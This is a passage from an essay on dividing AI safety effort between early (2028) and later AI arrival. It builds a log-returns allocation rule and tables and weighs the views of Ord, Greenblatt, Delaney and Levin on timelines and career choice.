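
Let the field's present budget be 1, and let s be the share it spends on the short-timeline world. Future additions F come from people and money that arrive too late for 2028, so they help only in the long-timeline world. If returns are logarithmic, equally tractable in both worlds, and work aimed at one world is useless in the other, the field should choose s to maximise

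p × ln(s) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s + F)

At the best division, one more unit of work has the same expected value in both worlds:

p / s = (1 − p) / (1 − s + F)

s = p × (1 + F)

The answer can't exceed 1, so the field spends everything on the short-timeline world if p × (1 + F) is 1 or more.

The short-timeline world should get a share of all present and future work equal to its probability. Future workers can't contribute to that share, so it has to come out of the present budget. At a 25% chance of early arrival and an F of 2, total work is three times the present budget, and a quarter of that is 75% of the present budget, which the field should spend on the 2028 scenario. If F is 3, the field should spend its entire present budget on that scenario.

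The table also shows the loss from a wrong division of effort, expressed as the percentage cut to all work, in both worlds, that would do equal damage.

| Future additions (F) | Best share for 2028 | Loss if the share is 25% | Loss if the share is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 6% | 3% |
| 2 | 75% | 12% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 16% | 1% |

A field that matches its effort to the raw probabilities loses a moderate amount if it keeps growing. A field that puts three-quarters of its effort into the 2028 scenario does well in every row except the first, where its loss is very large because nobody joins later to do the work it left undone.

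F is probably above 1. If all work done by 2028 counts as the present budget, steady growth of 25% a year makes F about 5. If headcount stays level after 2028, F is about 1.8 and the best share is 70%. If headcount halves, F is about 0.9 and the best share is 48%.

But the field doesn't know F in advance, which lowers the best share for 2028. If F is equally likely to be 0 or 4, its average is still 2, but the best share falls from 75% to 37%. An extra unit of work aimed at long timelines would be so valuable if no help arrives that this case accounts for most of its expected value.

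The rule also assumes that F will happen regardless of what people do now, but some future workers will join only because somebody trains students or founds a research group today. Suppose F is 2 and each unit of long-aimed work brings in one additional unit later. The best share for 2028 then falls from 75% to 50%, because each unit of long-aimed work adds two units in total. If each unit brings in three additional units, the share is 37.5%. Transfer between the worlds, which the earlier threshold formula includes, would make the exact division less important.

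### One person in a divided field

A person choosing a project should look at what the rest of the field is doing. With a 25% chance of early arrival and an F of 2, the value of one more unit of work depends on the field's current division as follows:

| Share of the field's present effort aimed at 2028 | Expected value of short-aimed work relative to long-aimed work |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 1.7 |
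| 75% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0.7 |

If the field has divided its effort well, work aimed at early AI arrival and work aimed at later arrival are equally valuable for an average person to do, so the choice depends on personal fit. Someone slightly better at one kind of work should specialise in it and doesn't need to divide their own week in the same proportions as the field.

Personal fit can also outweigh a poor division of the field's effort. In this example, a person who is twice as good at long-aimed work as at short-aimed work should aim at 2036 whenever the field puts more than 43% of its effort into 2028. Differences that large between one person's options are common. A senior official with access to ministers this year would waste that access by starting a ten-year research programme, while few 17-year-olds could influence an AI company by 2028.

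Delaney thinks people should focus on different arrival times even if they agree on every probability. He says staff at leading AI companies and people in important government posts should focus on very early arrival, and high-school students on later arrival. He adds that many people in the field are junior, so they will have more influence if AI comes late. Ord similarly says in the interview that somebody should cover each plausible period, but individuals needn't hedge against all of them. He thinks a person with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't drop it because AI might come first. Forethought's advice also depends on the type of work.

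The advantage of planning for one arrival date over another can also be too small to act on. A commenter on the "argmax" post imagined someone who would have eight times as much impact if AI came late, but thought early arrival seven times as likely. Work aimed at late arrival is then 14% better in expectation. The commenter worried that acting every day as if AI would arrive at an unlikely date would create enough cognitive dissonance to be counterproductive, and a loss of motivation could easily outweigh the 14% advantage.

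People can be wrong about their own fit, especially if they have never tried research. Some plans test fit early, such as doing an internship before a doctorate, and some teach the person about timelines. None of these calculations include those benefits.

### Hedging or betting

Ord defines hedging as giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone justifies, because society is least prepared for it. He strongly recommends this to governments, academics and civil society, which he thinks hedge too little. He worries that people who specialise in AI risk may have gone beyond hedging to betting that AI will come soon.

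The division rule gives one way to tell a hedge from an excessive hedge. In the running example, where p is 25%, any share for 2028 above 25% is a hedge in Ord's sense. It becomes excessive only above p × (1 + F), which is 75% if F is 2. So Ord could be right that the field weights early arrival far above its probability, and that weighting could still be justified.

He also wants people to plan for a changed world. They should consider policies that would be impossible today, avoid compromising their values to please current company and government leaders, and avoid statements that will discredit them if AI arrives late. He suggests spending less time on daily AI news. Most of this requires little sacrifice, and the advice about credibility would make work aimed at early AI less harmful if timelines are long.

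Replying to the essay, Greenblatt agreed that timelines should be broad but argued that most people, or at least most of the field's labour weighted by quality, should focus on early arrival. The reasons include neglectedness and that less will have changed by then, which makes work easier to target. Greenblatt also thinks people reason better about near, concrete problems than distant ones, mostly for psychological reasons. That could be true, but it is hard to quantify.

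Much of the disagreement with Ord comes from probabilities. Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research and development at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, and reported that deferring to other experts changes these estimates little. Ord gives transformative AI about 20% within five years. If "early" means within five years, the break-even multiplier is 1 for Greenblatt and 4 for Ord. At a multiplier of 3 they would make opposite choices, while at 6 both would aim early. Part of the gap may not be a real disagreement, because transformative AI could come some time after full automation.

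Greenblatt's probabilities have also changed quickly. In the spring update for Redwood Research, Greenblatt raised the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%, and called these guesses unstable. The change lowers the break-even multiplier from 5.7 to about 2.4, enough to reverse many career decisions within a few months. Someone partway through a two-year degree can't easily adjust to revisions like that, which is another reason to prefer plans that work tolerably well at both dates.

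Delaney's recommendation is between Ord's and Greenblatt's. He finds the reasons for acting on early dates a bit stronger than those for acting on late ones, and tentatively suggests that people focus on their 30th-percentile timeline, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. Interpolating between the forecasts given earlier puts that date in autumn 2028 for Metaculus, early 2029 for Greenblatt and about 2033 for Ord.

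Planning around the 30th percentile implies that work counts about 2.3 times as much before that date as after it (0.7/0.3), which makes that date the midpoint of the weighted distribution. Levin's multipliers move the midpoint further, to roughly the 22nd percentile of Greenblatt's importance weights, around the start of 2030. Delaney calls the 30th-percentile rule very simplistic, since in theory people should add up the effects of their actions across all dates. It is still an easy correction for someone who would otherwise plan around a median.

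### Where the effort goes now

Ord's worry is an empirical claim, but no one seems to have published a count of safety work by the AI arrival date it is meant for. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), the staff count that Hazem used, separates technical workers from non-technical ones. Both groups include people whose work could be useful next year and people whose work needs a decade, so the split is little help in sorting work by date.

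Other evidence is impressionistic. Ord notices many more pleas for work on very early arrival than on late arrival, but this is a poor measure because people may call most loudly for whatever they think is missing. Levin suspects that the field's current distribution isn't far from the weighted one, which puts 44% on the years before 2029. Delaney thinks it could be interesting to analyse how the community divides its effort between timelines, and one of his readers proposed a table of specific projects against arrival dates, with a rough estimate of leverage in each cell.

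A count would be useful because the division rule applies to total work, including past work. Suppose F is 2 and the field has already done half a budget's worth of work that helps only if AI arrives early. Total work is then 3.5 budgets, and the short-timeline world should get a quarter of that, or 0.875. Past work has supplied 0.5, so only 37.5% of the present budget should go to preparing for arrival in 2028, instead of 75%. If the past work had helped only with late arrival, the right share would be 87.5%.

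A survey could ask researchers and grantmakers how much of their project's value would remain if AI arrived in 2028, and how much if it arrived in 2036. They would probably overstate the value of their own projects, but their answers would still help check Ord's suspicion and Levin's guess. Counting staff by job title wouldn't be enough, because many projects help at several dates.
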